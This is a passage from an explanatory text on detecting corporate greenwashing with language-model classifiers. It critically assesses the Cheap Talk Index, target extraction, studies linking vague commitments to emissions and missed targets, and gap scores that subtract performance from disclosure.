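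One explanation is that companies found it increasingly useful to sound committed but were no more willing to make specific commitments. Another is that the place where they reported on climate changed. The TCFD encouraged companies to put climate information in their annual reports, and a company could do this by writing a general summary there and leaving the figures in its sustainability report. Its CTI would then rise even if its promises across both documents had become no vaguer. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in January 2021, so it omits those that had shrunk or failed by then.

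### How reliable are the specificity labels?

The most serious objection to the CTI is that annotators barely agree on which paragraphs are specific. Calamai and colleagues report in their survey of greenwashing detection that the annotators' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.17, below the common minimum of 0.67. If two annotators each labeled half the paragraphs "specific", an alpha of 0.17 would mean that they agreed on about 59 paragraphs in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

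Some environmental text is easier to label. The survey gives an alpha of 0.82 for a project that identified green claims in marketing tweets, but 0.47 for one that looked for environmental claims in company reports. Tweets are short and make sense by themselves, whereas a paragraph in a report may depend on a target that the company set out three pages earlier.

The specificity classifier's F1 was 77 out of 100, barely better than the simpler methods that Bingler and colleagues trained on the same labels. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, scored 75 using only unordered words and 76 using word representations from an earlier neural network. The classifier for commitments and actions did slightly better, with an F1 of 81 against 76 for the method that used only unordered words.

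*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found much the same in 2025. DistilRoBERTa, fine-tuned without any extra climate training, had a macro-F1 of 77.5 on specificity, so the two million climate paragraphs appear to have added little. A classifier based on word frequencies had 72.4. With only 320 test paragraphs, each score is uncertain by about five points either way, and the two ranges overlap. Three general language models from 2024, given written instructions but no labelled examples, scored between 68.0 and 76.5. Current models are much stronger, but even the best model needs a rule for whether "red lines" with no stated thresholds count as specific.

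A classifier can score 77 even though any two annotators often disagree, because a group that votes or talks through its disagreements can produce fairly consistent final labels. The classifier then learns the group's habits. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek warn that fine-tuned models may pick up conventions that annotators discussed informally and never wrote into their instructions. A high score would then show that the classifier reproduces those annotators' judgements well, but not that it recognises vague commitments as an investor or a regulator would.

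They also examined 503 cases, across all their datasets, in which the language model GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label. They judged the model clearly wrong in 44.6% of cases, the official label clearly wrong in 16.6%, and the remaining 38.8% debatable. For commitments and actions, 9 of the 20 cases they sampled involved gaps in the instructions, which don't explain how to label a description of a company's values or its existing procedures. Sorting the errors also required judgement, and two people who independently sorted a subset agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.395.

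There is some evidence that the specificity scores capture more than the habits of one group. Florstedt and colleagues ran the classifier on their 150 German reports and found that reports with low specificity also tended to offer weaker support for their claims elsewhere in the same document. They measured support with a different language model, which compares sentences by meaning. But both measures come from the company's own text, so a report full of detail would do well on both, whether or not the details were true.

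### What labelling errors do to the index

Suppose the specificity classifier labels 77% of vague commitments correctly and 77% of specific ones. (An F1 of 77 doesn't imply exactly this, but it makes the arithmetic simple.) If the true share of vague commitments is p, the classifier correctly flags 77% of them and wrongly flags 23% of the rest, so on average:

measured CTI = 0.77p + 0.23(1 − p) = 0.23 + 0.54p

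A company whose true share of vague commitments is 0.60 gets a measured CTI of about 0.55, and a company with a true share of 0.30 gets about 0.39, so the real difference of 0.30 shrinks to 0.16. A company that made only specific commitments would score 0.23 on average, and one that made only vague commitments would score 0.77.

Chance also affects the score of a single report. Consider two companies with ten commitments each, six of them vague at one company and three at the other. With these error rates, and assuming independent errors, the classifier would rank the vaguer company as the more specific one about 13% of the time and tie the two another 14% of the time, so their scores would be a poor basis for accusing either company.

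Averaging over thousands of reports reduces the random scatter from misclassified paragraphs but leaves the shrinkage, so the usual defense that mistakes average out is only partly true. A company whose true share is 0.60 has an expected score of 0.55, however many commitments it makes. With ten commitments, its score will typically be within about 0.13 of 0.55, and with 1,000 commitments, within about 0.013.

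The shrinkage is tolerable for some purposes. If the error rates are the same for everyone, the formula preserves the order of large groups, and a researcher who finds a difference between them has probably understated it. The same applies to trends, so a true rise in the CTI from 0.50 to 0.64 would appear as a rise from 0.50 to about 0.58. Constant errors could not have created the upward trend from 2010 to 2020.

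Averaging doesn't remove classification errors when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose half the commitments of both banks and cement makers are truly vague. Banks write about "proprietary screening criteria" and "financed-emissions methodologies", and the classifier might mistake this technical vocabulary for detail. If it catches only 60% of the banks' vague commitments and wrongly flags 10% of their specific ones, the banks' average CTI is 0.35. If it catches 85% of the cement makers' vague commitments and wrongly flags 25% of their specific ones, their average is 0.55. The gap of 0.20 comes entirely from classification errors, and collecting more reports would make researchers more confident in the gap without reducing it.

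Comparing banks only with other banks removes much of this problem. So does including a constant for each sector in each year, as Bingler and colleagues do in their regressions. Neither helps if the errors depend on who wrote the report. A company might hire a consultancy that puts a number in every paragraph, as in "Across our 40 plants and 9,000 employees, we are committed to a low-carbon future." The numbers have nothing to do with the promise, but they could mislead a classifier that relies on surface features. Calamai and colleagues describe an experiment on a related task, detecting green claims in tweets, in which swapping individual words or characters could disrupt classifiers.

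Researchers could correct for known errors if they had labels more trustworthy than the classifier's. They would label a sample of paragraphs from each industry by hand, estimate the classifier's error rates there, and solve the formula for p. But with an alpha of 0.17, the "true" share depends on who labels the sample, so two teams could make different corrections and each defend its own.

*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applies four classifiers of this kind, for sentiment, commitment, specificity and the ambition of targets, to reports from 828 US-listed companies. It finds that companies that write mostly about climate risks often make explicit commitments too. The weakness of the specificity labels matters less for this finding than it would for ranking the companies by vagueness.

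### Extracting the parts of a target

A program can look for the details that would make a commitment specific, instead of judging specificity directly. Schimanski, Bingler and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *ClimateBERT-NetZero*. They worked with the Net Zero Tracker, which records the climate targets of countries, regions, cities and companies, and assembled about 3,500 texts. Each was labelled as containing a net-zero target, a target to reduce emissions by a certain amount, or no target.

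After fine-tuning on these texts, ClimateBERT assigned the right label 96.6% of the time. Schimanski and colleagues also ran it on 300 sentences from sustainability reports and judged 98% of its labels correct. As with climate topics, the vocabulary is usually enough to identify the label. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a classifier using only word frequencies reached a macro-F1 of 94.8. Some of the remaining errors occur because each text can have only one label, but a company that promises a 55% cut by 2030 and zero emissions by 2050 has both kinds of target.

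A separate question-answering model then extracts the details. A researcher gives it the text and asks, for example, by which year the company wants to reach its target, and it returns a short answer from the text. Schimanski and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the number that human readers had recorded:

| Detail | Accuracy on all texts | Accuracy on texts that contain the detail |
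| --- | --- | --- |
| Net-zero target: deadline | 95% | 95% |
| Reduction target: deadline | 84% | 90% |
| Reduction target: percentage | 88% | 91% |
| Reduction target: base year | 68% | 80% |

The base year is the year from which a company measures its cut, and it can determine whether a target requires any further reduction. Suppose Halden, which now emits 4.0 million tonnes a year, promises a 20% cut by 2030. If the base year is the current one, Halden must reduce emissions to 3.2 million tonnes. But if it is 2010, when Halden emitted 5.0 million tonnes, the target is 4.0 million, which Halden already meets. The program gets the base year wrong more often than any other detail of a reduction target. If errors in the three details were independent, the program would get all three right for only about half of the texts (0.84 × 0.88 × 0.68 ≈ 0.50).

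Schimanski and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping only the model's high-confidence answers. For percentages, accuracy rose from 88% to 93%, but they had to discard 65% of the texts. That may suit a researcher who wants a clean sample of targets, but not one who wants to score every company. The discarded texts may also be the unclear ones, which a researcher studying vagueness needs.

Extracting details makes disagreements easier to settle. Two people may never agree on whether a paragraph is "specific", but they can check whether it gives a base year. A researcher can also state which details a target must include, instead of leaving that to the annotators' intuition. However, the method covers only numerical emissions targets, so it would miss a detailed promise to replace a kiln or stop buying coal.

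### Grading commitments from vague to implemented

A graded scale can cover more kinds of commitment than extraction, and it loses less information than a yes-or-no label. Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, using A3CG, a dataset in which annotators had paired each sustainability topic in a statement with one of three levels of action: indeterminate, planning or implemented. For example, "we care about waste" would be indeterminate, "we will open a recycling line" planning, and "we opened a recycling line in March" implemented.

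This classification separates promises from past actions, which the CTI combines. But it has only three levels, so it doesn't separate a plan with a budget and a deadline from a vaguer one. Halden's dated promise to replace a kiln and an undated intention to replace one "in due course" could both count as planning.

Braun and colleagues tested whether a model had learned to tell talk from action in general, or only to recognize the phrases that distinguish them in particular topics. They withheld some topics from training, then tested the model on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. A fine-tuned version of T5, an open language model from Google, had an average F1 of 64.5 on familiar topics and 44.7 on unfamiliar ones.

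They then added training objectives that change how the model represents statements internally. One makes the representations of statements more similar if they share a topic and level of action, and less similar otherwise. Another teaches the model the order of the levels. With the full method, T5's scores rose to 67.6 on familiar topics and 49.0 on unfamiliar ones. A prediction counts as correct only if both the topic and the level of action are right, so these scores are not comparable with the specificity classifier's 77. Some of the drop on unfamiliar topics may come from failing to recognise the topic.

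The method helped larger models less. Of the five models with seven or eight billion parameters, four did worse on unfamiliar topics with the full method than with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 42.5 to 39.1. Only DeepSeek-7B improved, from 31.9 to 32.9. These averages, reported by Braun and colleagues, contradict their claim that the method improved performance on familiar topics without making it worse on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who wants to move a commitment classifier to a new subject should therefore expect to label new examples and test it again there, even if it did well on the old one.

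## Testing vague commitments against emissions and controversies

A high Cheap Talk Index is worrying mainly if companies that write vaguely also do worse on climate. Bingler and colleagues tested this with the yearly scores of the same MSCI World companies. They looked at which companies make vague commitments, whether those companies' emissions grow faster, and whether vague commitments go with bad publicity. The coefficients quoted here are from their presentation slides. In the abstract of their 2024 article, they report relations in the same directions but give no sizes, so the final estimates may differ a little.

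### Climate initiatives

To find out which companies write vaguely, Bingler and colleagues relate the CTI to membership of three climate initiatives:

CTI = α + β₁ × TCFD + β₂ × SBT + β₃ × CA100 + controls + country effect + sector-by-year effect + error

TCFD is 1 if the company publicly supports the TCFD's recommendations and 0 if it doesn't. SBT is 1 if the company has announced a target under the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' targets against climate science. CA100 is 1 if the company is targeted by Climate Action 100+, a campaign in which large investors press heavy emitters to cut emissions and disclose more. β₃ is therefore the average difference in CTI between companies the campaign targets and others in the same sector and year, after allowing for country, the other two initiatives and the company's finances.

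| | 2010–2020, no controls | 2010–2020, with controls | 2017–2020, with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate Action 100+ target | −0.063 | −0.036 | −0.041 |
| TCFD supporter | +0.035 | +0.039 | +0.025 (p = 0.08) |
| Science-based target | −0.009 (p = 0.41) | +0.001 (p = 0.94) | +0.001 (p = 0.95) |

A coefficient of −0.036 is small. If Halden Cement and a competitor each make 25 climate commitments, and the campaign targets only Halden, we'd expect Halden to make about one fewer vague commitment than the competitor. The true difference may be closer to two, because the classifier's labelling errors shrink the measured gaps between groups.

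Investors picked heavy emitters as the campaign's targets, and these are mostly large companies with long experience of answering questions about carbon. Adding financial controls cuts the coefficient almost in half, from −0.063 to −0.036, so differences between companies seem to account for much of the raw gap. Bingler and colleagues also find a lower CTI in the year after a company is a target (−0.040), but a company that always wrote specifically would score low in that year too. A better test would compare each company's CTI before and after the campaign picked it. The regression doesn't make this comparison because it has no company effects.

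In the abstract of their working paper, Bingler and colleagues wrote that engagement-based initiatives "effectively reduce cheap talk". In the published abstract, they describe only an association, which is all the evidence supports.

The positive coefficient for TCFD supporters is less robust. In the years since the TCFD published its recommendations, it is only 0.025, or 0.013 (p = 0.31) using the previous year's support. Without country effects, the coefficient for the whole period more than doubles to 0.085, which suggests that TCFD supporters are concentrated in countries where companies generally write more vaguely. Bingler and colleagues wrote in an article for investors that supporting the TCFD "led to an increase in cheap talk", but it is just as plausible that companies with little to report found it convenient to sign up.

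There may also be an innocent reason why companies that adopt a reporting standard write more vaguely. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, calculated the CTI for the sustainability reports of companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies. The median rose from 0.550 in 2020–2023 to 0.592 in 2024, the first year of reporting under a new EU directive. The increase is about as large as the TCFD and Climate Action 100+ coefficients. Bax and colleagues point out that standard templates and legal caution could produce generic language without any intent to mislead. They also can't tell whether the directive caused the rise, because they have only one year of data under it and no comparison group.

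### Larger emitters disclose more

Other evidence suggests that the campaign's targets would have written more specifically even without it. *Discourse vs emissions* sorts its 828 US-listed companies into eight classes by emissions and labels a report "specific" if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs are specific. In the class with the lowest Scope 1 emissions, 66% of companies had specific reports, compared with all companies in the highest class. Larger emitters were also more likely to have reports with a high share of commitments. More than 90% of companies did from the third class upwards, compared with about 82% in the lowest classes.

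The paper's hypothesis was that high emitters would write generic commitments or none at all. The paper lists this hypothesis as supported, but these figures suggest the opposite. The only exception is that high emitters were less likely than medium emitters to have emissions targets.

There are two main explanations for why larger emitters disclose more. According to legitimacy theory, companies with poor records write more to build their image and keep public acceptance. The other explanation is real exposure, since heavy emitters have to pay for carbon permits and replace plants. Timing could distinguish the two. Image-building should increase after bad publicity even if investment stays the same, whereas a response to exposure should follow carbon prices and new rules. *Discourse vs emissions* uses only one report per company, so it can't test either explanation.

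Company size further complicates the comparison. Among the companies with the lowest market value, 69% had specific reports, compared with 95% of those with the highest. Large companies tend to emit more and also have more staff to write reports. The paper tabulates emissions and size separately and does not estimate the effect of one while holding the other constant. The pattern also varies by industry. Only 70% of energy companies had specific reports, compared with 88% of basic materials companies, although both industries emit heavily.

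A study that compared companies' vagueness with their total emissions would probably find that vague companies emit less, largely because they are small or in light industries. Bingler and colleagues reduce this problem by using emissions growth rather than total emissions, and by comparing companies in the same sector and year.

### Emissions growth

The emissions regression has the form given earlier, with emissions growth on the left and the CTI on the right. The results depend heavily on the period and on which emissions it includes:

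| | Scope 1 and 2 | Total emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2020 | −0.098 (p = 0.38) | −0.017 (p = 0.86) |
| 2017–2020 | +0.073 (p = 0.28) | +0.320 (p = 0.0003) |

The significant coefficient is large. If growth is expressed as a fraction, total emissions grew about 3.2 percentage points faster at a company with a CTI 0.1 above its peers'. The slides contain a second, unlabelled pair of estimates for 2017–2020, with coefficients of 0.135 (p = 0.01) for Scope 1 and 2 and 0.323 for total emissions.

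Over the whole period there was no detectable relation. Because that period includes 2017–2020, vaguer companies' total emissions must have grown more slowly than those of less vague companies in the earlier years. Counting each observation equally, the coefficient for 2010–2016 would be roughly −0.26. The relation may have changed because climate commitments became more common and more important to investors, so that vagueness began to indicate something it hadn't before. The change could also be due to chance, although Bingler and colleagues use the same split in their other regressions, so they probably didn't choose it to get this result.

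The strongest result is also the most vulnerable to bad data, because total emissions include Scope 3, which data providers often have to estimate. Suppose Halden's Scope 1 and 2 emissions stay at 4.0 million tonnes, but its data provider changes its method and raises the Scope 3 estimate from 1.0 to 1.8 million. Halden's total emissions appear to grow by 16%, though nothing has changed at its plants. If companies that write vaguely are also less likely to report Scope 3, such revisions will affect them more often and could create a spurious relation with the CTI. Repeating the regression with only reported figures would help, and Bingler and colleagues' data would allow it.

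Even a genuine relation would not show that vague writing leads to higher emissions. The equation compares the CTI with emissions growth in the same year, and a company writes its annual report after the year has ended, so managers who know that emissions rose have a reason to avoid specifics. The equation also has no financial controls, so the relation could be due to rapid expansion. Expansion could raise a company's emissions and also make its report vaguer, perhaps because the company hasn't yet decided what to do about its new plants.

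The R-squared, the share of the variation in emissions growth that the regression explains, is between 0.015 and 0.073. This includes the variation explained by country and sector-by-year effects, so the CTI's own share is even smaller. An average difference between groups can still be real when the R-squared is low, because emissions change for many reasons, including mergers and plant closures. But an investor can learn very little from Halden's CTI about whether its emissions will rise.

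### Environmental controversies

Bingler and colleagues measure bad publicity using RepRisk's records of environmental incidents in the news, which they combine into an index of how severe, new and widely reported the incidents were. They run the regression in both directions.

When the CTI is the outcome, a 0.1 increase in the controversy index is associated with a CTI about 0.015 higher (p = 0.02). Bingler and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that companies use vague commitments to repair their reputations. When controversies are the outcome, they use the previous year's CTI, so in this regression the commitments are measured before the controversies. The coefficient is 0.0058 for the whole period (p = 0.08) and 0.0110 for 2017–2020 (p = 0.01), so a CTI 0.1 higher is associated with a controversy index about 0.001 higher the next year.

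Measuring the CTI before the outcome doesn't rule out a common cause. Some companies are in the news for pollution year after year and also write vaguely year after year, and without company effects the regression can't distinguish this from one leading to the other. Media attention also matters. Companies that devoted more of their annual reports to climate had more controversies the following year (coefficient 0.030, p = 0.04, for the whole period). This is probably because companies in exposed industries both write more about climate and attract more reporters, since it seems unlikely that writing about climate gets a company into trouble.

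### When talk goes with lower emissions

Other measures of talk give a more favourable picture. In *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (2022, revised 2026), Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues studied earnings calls at 4,921 companies worldwide from 2002 to 2024. They measured "discretionary" climate talk, the part that a company's characteristics don't predict. Companies with more of it went on to cut their emissions more. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to analysts' questions, and in industries where the technology for quick cuts exists. In energy and other industries where emissions are harder to cut, the reductions took longer, which Dzieliński and colleagues interpret as slow implementation rather than pure greenwashing.

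This doesn't contradict the CTI results, because how much a company says about climate is different from how vague its promises are. Managers may also find it harder to bluff in a live answer than in a report that lawyers have edited. Results in the 2024 version of the paper, by Dzielinski, Eugster and colleagues, fit this explanation. After the Paris Agreement of 2015, only remarks in answers still predicted changes in emissions, which suggests that climate talk had become routine in prepared speeches. In the United States, climate talk did not predict cuts.

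Share prices fell in response to discretionary talk, especially in energy companies' prepared remarks. If that reaction is typical, talking about climate on an earnings call isn't what economists call "cheap talk", because it can lower the company's share price.

Coen, Herman and Pegram (2022), in *Are corporate climate efforts genuine?*, compared the text of 725 sustainability reports with changes in emissions over ten years. They found that some kinds of commitment seemed genuine, but many amounted to "little more than 'greenwashing'".

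A much smaller test shows why a low greenwashing score and a high emissions figure can both be correct. *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (Capetz, Chance and colleagues, 2023) fitted a formula for greenwashing risk to ten passages that experts had labelled. The formula adds points for positive sentiment and commitments and subtracts points for specificity and hedging. The researchers used it to label training data for a version of ClimateBERT, which they then applied to reports from six oil, gas and technology companies. Neither the formula nor the model flagged any of the reports as a greenwashing risk, although the oil producer APA had extremely high emissions for its revenue.

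Capetz and colleagues suggest that this may reveal an error in their formula. That is quite possible, since its four coefficients were fitted to ten examples. But high emissions don't make a report misleading. In one of the ten passages, the cement company LafargeHolcim wrote that its industry's high carbon intensity could harm its reputation. The experts didn't consider this greenwashing, because the company was admitting to poor performance. A researcher who uses emissions to check a greenwashing classifier would count such a company as a missed case.

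### Targets that reached their deadline

All these regressions compare a company's talk with an outcome it may never have promised. If Halden promised to cut emissions per tonne of cement and its total emissions rose because it sold more cement, it may have kept its promise. Checking whether a company met a target by its due date avoids this problem, because the company is judged against what it promised.

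Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined the outcomes of 2020 emissions targets at 1,041 companies. They used targets and progress reported to CDP, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%. They classed a target as "failed" if the company still reported on it in 2021 but hadn't reached it, and as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before then without reaching it.

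| Outcome | Companies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair's financial statements, for example, did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

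Some companies dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one, so a disappearance isn't necessarily a failure. Jiang and colleagues checked the companies whose vanished targets were for absolute emissions, and calculated that 63% would have missed them. If that rate held for all 320, about 290 companies in the whole sample would have fallen short, or 28% instead of 8.5%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

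Counting only admitted failures can give a badly misleading picture of which industries keep their promises. Just two energy companies had failed targets, but about 39% had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry. Disappearances were also more common in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that where companies face more pressure for missing a target, quietly dropping it may do them less harm.

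Missing a target had few visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, after the companies had acknowledged them. On average, companies that missed their targets saw no significant fall in their share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings compared with companies that met theirs. Yet announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings.

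News coverage may affect share prices. Over about two weeks around the articles on Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected. Two companies are too few to rely on, but if the pattern is real, investors penalize companies that admit failure but not those that say nothing.

These results are a problem for the CTI. Nearly a third of the targets in the study disappeared, even though every target had an amount and a date. A good classifier would label such targets specific, which would lower the company's score.

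The study relies on companies' own reports of their progress. Jiang and colleagues compared the outcomes with emissions data and found that companies with failed targets had cut emissions less, but those data also came from the companies. Companies with 2020 targets also had better environmental performance than others that report to CDP, so the results may overstate how well companies in general perform. The next large group of targets expires in 2030. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of these targets are at risk.

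### Predicting emissions from financial accounts

Because most emissions figures come from the companies themselves, some researchers try to predict what a company ought to emit and treat a lower figure as suspicious. Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, trained a machine-learning model to predict US companies' Scope 1 emissions from their total assets, profitability, investment, debt and market valuation. They then calculated a margin of error for small, medium and large companies, wide enough to contain the true figure about 95% of the time. The divergence score is:

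score = (predicted emissions − reported emissions) / margin of error

The score is zero if the company reports more emissions than the model predicts. If Halden reports 4 million tonnes and the model predicts 10 million, its shortfall is 6 million. The margin for a medium-sized company like Halden is 55 million tonnes, so Halden's score is 6 divided by 55, or about 0.11.

In this example, the model's range for Halden runs from below zero to 65 million tonnes, so almost any figure Halden reported would be consistent with it. The margin for large companies is 271 million tonnes, although the average company in the training data emits 15.6 million and the median company 0.9 million. With margins this wide, researchers can rarely show that a low figure is false.

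Bose and Bouraoui find that 59.6% of companies report lower emissions than predicted, and they treat this as a sign of widespread underreporting. But it may only reflect how unevenly emissions are distributed. A few companies emit so much that they pull the average far above the median, so a model that predicts averages will predict too much for most companies, even if all of them report honestly.

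The larger problem is that the "reported" figures are the plant-level emissions that companies submit to the Environmental Protection Agency, not figures from their sustainability reports. Bose and Bouraoui also use these emissions as the true values for training the model, so the score measures the model's prediction error. A company with unusually clean plants would get a high score for the same reason as a company that lied.

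Bose and Bouraoui also report that companies with higher scores had lower market valuations the following year (p = 0.002) and conclude that investors punish deception. But the emissions model uses the previous year's valuation as an input and predicts lower emissions for very highly valued companies. Companies with low valuations therefore tend to get higher predictions and higher scores. Valuations tend to persist, and the regression doesn't control for the earlier valuation, so the relation could appear even if every company's figures were correct.

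Higher scores were also associated with lower profitability the next year, and in that regression Bose and Bouraoui do control for earlier profits. But a low valuation often means investors already expect profits to fall. A more direct check would compare the Scope 1 figures in companies' sustainability reports with the agency's records for the same plants.

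## Subtracting performance from talk: gap scores

A regression gives the average relation between talk and performance across many companies, but investors and regulators often want a number for a single company. A gap score provides one by subtracting the company's performance from its talk. This approach fits a review by Bernini and others, cited by Calamai and colleagues, that found no agreed definition of greenwashing beyond a gap between a company's actions and its disclosure.

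### How to calculate a gap score

Talk and performance come in different units, so researchers first standardise them, often among companies in the same industry and year. They subtract the group's average from each company's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Suppose cement makers' talk scores average 40 this year with a standard deviation of 10, and their performance scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. Halden Cement scores 55 for talk and 50 for performance:

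talk = (55 − 40) / 10 = 1.5

performance = (50 − 60) / 20 = −0.5

gap = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0

Researchers usually call a large positive gap greenwashing. A large negative gap, where a company understates its achievements, is sometimes called brownwashing.

Standardised scores are relative, so the average gap in each group is always zero. They can't show how common greenwashing is. If every cement maker began to exaggerate by the same amount, none of their scores would change.

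Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, calculated gap scores for 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. They measured talk with Bloomberg's environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosure score, which reflects how many of more than 900 items a company publishes, from carbon dioxide emissions to board meeting attendance. They measured performance with ESG ratings from Asset4, an agency that later became part of Refinitiv. They standardised both measures across the whole sample, and subtracted each sector's average gap before running regressions.

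Yu and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign of greenwashing. The median score was 0.059, so by that standard more than half the companies were greenwashing. But when scores are centred near zero, roughly half of any sample will be above zero, however honest the companies are.

A more serious problem is that Bloomberg's score counts bad news as well as good. If Halden publishes its accidents, waste and emissions in full, its talk score goes up. If those figures are poor, its performance score is low, so the method counts its candour as greenwashing. The sectors with the highest average gap scores were materials (0.15), energy (0.15) and utilities (0.12), which include many heavy emitters. Heavy emitters tend to disclose more, so companies in these sectors could get high gap scores without misleading anyone.

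Scores were lower for companies with a larger share of independent directors, more institutional investors or a foreign stock exchange listing, and for companies in less corrupt countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that scrutiny deters greenwashing. The association with independent directors was one of the strongest, but a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a score only about 0.09 lower, compared with a standard deviation of 0.79.

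It is also unclear whether the directors affect talk, performance or both. In a linear regression, the coefficient for a gap is the coefficient for talk minus the coefficient for performance, so a lower gap can mean better performance or less disclosure. Some of the relation may also come from how performance is measured. Asset4's governance rating covers how well a company's board is set up to serve its shareholders, so appointing independent directors may improve the rating directly.

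Companies in countries with fewer political rights had lower greenwashing scores, contrary to the scrutiny explanation and to what Yu and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that political freedom also gives companies more room to lobby and to promote a green image. Alternatively, companies in less free countries may publish less, which would lower their scores whatever their conduct.

### Different companies with the same gap

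Some researchers use percentiles instead of standard deviations, which makes another weakness of subtraction easier to see. Here a company at the 90th percentile for talk says more than 90% of its peers:

| Company | Talk | Performance | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkative, fairly good performer | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Quiet, poor performer | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Silent polluter | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Modest, good performer | 40 | 80 | −40 |

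The first two companies have the same gap, although one performs better than most of its peers and the other is near the bottom. The silent polluter performs as badly as the second company but scores zero. That score is reasonable as a measure of exaggeration, but an investor who used the gap to choose companies would prefer the silent polluter to the first company, which has a much better record. The second company could also reduce its gap to zero by deleting most of its sustainability report.

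The simplest remedy is to publish the talk and performance scores alongside the gap. Readers who want to avoid polluters can then check the performance score, and those looking for exaggeration can compare it with the talk score.

Another remedy is to estimate how much companies with a given level of performance usually talk, and then measure how far each company departs from that:

expected talk = a + b × performance

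residual = actual talk − expected talk

Simple subtraction assumes that b is 1, so that a company scoring one point higher on performance should also score one point higher on talk. In practice b is usually smaller. When both scores are standardised, b equals the correlation between them, r, which we can calculate from the spread of the gap scores. The variance of the gap scores is 2 − 2r, so the standard deviation of 0.79 that Yu and colleagues report implies a correlation of about 0.69.

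If the same slope held for percentiles, the expected talk percentile would be about 22 for a company at the 10th percentile for performance and about 64 for one at the 70th. The residuals would then be about 26 for the first company in the table, which says far more than is usual for its performance, about 8 for the second, which is fairly typical, and −12 for the silent polluter.

Subtraction is also biased against poor performers. By these figures, a company that talks a typical amount has a gap of about 12 if its performance is at the 10th percentile and about −12 if it is at the 90th. A researcher who finds that poor performers have larger gaps may therefore have found only that talk and performance are imperfectly correlated.

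Residuals also have a weakness, because they measure companies against typical behaviour. If most poor performers exaggerate, the expected amount of talk includes that exaggeration, and only companies that exaggerate even more stand out.

Yu and colleagues came close to using residuals when they plotted countries' average performance against their average disclosure. They suggested that companies in countries below the regression line, such as Japan and South Korea, may be more likely to greenwash. But Japanese and South Korean companies averaged only 11 and 13 out of 100 for governance, compared with 51 for the whole sample. These low scores may reflect how boards in those countries are traditionally organised more than any attempt to mislead.

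### Exaggeration and undue modesty in tonnes

Researchers don't need to standardise talk and performance if they can measure both in the same unit. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) does this for 54 US electric utilities between 1995 and 2003. The utilities reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary registry run by the Department of Energy. Kim and Lyon calculated the actual cuts from the fuel each utility burned, which it had to report to the federal energy regulator in certified accounts. Each fuel contains a known amount of carbon, and power plants had no practical way to capture carbon dioxide at the time, so fuel use is a good guide to emissions.

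Their score is the difference between the two cuts as a share of the reported one:

score = (reported cut − actual cut) / reported cut

Suppose a utility reports cutting its emissions by 100,000 tonnes. If it really cut 80,000, its score is 0.2, an exaggeration. If it cut 130,000, its score is −0.3, which Kim and Lyon call undue modesty. If its emissions rose by 50,000 tonnes, the actual cut is −50,000 and the score is 1.5.

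A score of zero on this scale means that the company reported its emissions cut correctly. Kim and Lyon could therefore examine how common exaggeration was, which a standardised score doesn't allow. The scores clustered around zero, with a median of 5.5%. Many utilities overstated their cuts and many understated them.

A utility might hide its environmental progress because shareholders could see it as a waste of money. Consistent with this, utilities understated their cuts more after state deregulation exposed them to competition, especially when profits were low. Growing utilities tended to overstate their cuts, perhaps because they needed permits and wanted regulators' goodwill. This link between growth and overstatement was weaker in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members. At average membership, it was about a third as strong as with no members.

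The registry's loose rules may explain some of the exaggeration without any intent to mislead. A utility could report on a single project instead of the whole company, and could compare its emissions with a hypothetical baseline. A growing utility might truthfully report that its new gas plant emitted 100,000 tonnes less than a coal plant would have, even as its total emissions rose. Kim and Lyon found no significant effect of reporting on projects rather than the whole company, but differences in baselines could still explain some of the exaggeration.

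The sample also excludes utilities that didn't join the registry. Kim and Lyon point out that some of those had cut their emissions and said nothing, so undue modesty was probably more common in the industry than in their data.

Selective disclosure can also be expressed as a gap between two percentages: the share of indicators a company discloses minus the share of its environmental damage that those indicators cover. Suppose Halden publishes eight out of ten environmental indicators, but the two it withholds account for 90% of its environmental damage. It has disclosed 80% of the indicators and 10% of the damage, a gap of 70 points. If it published only those two, the gap would be 20 − 90 = −70 points.

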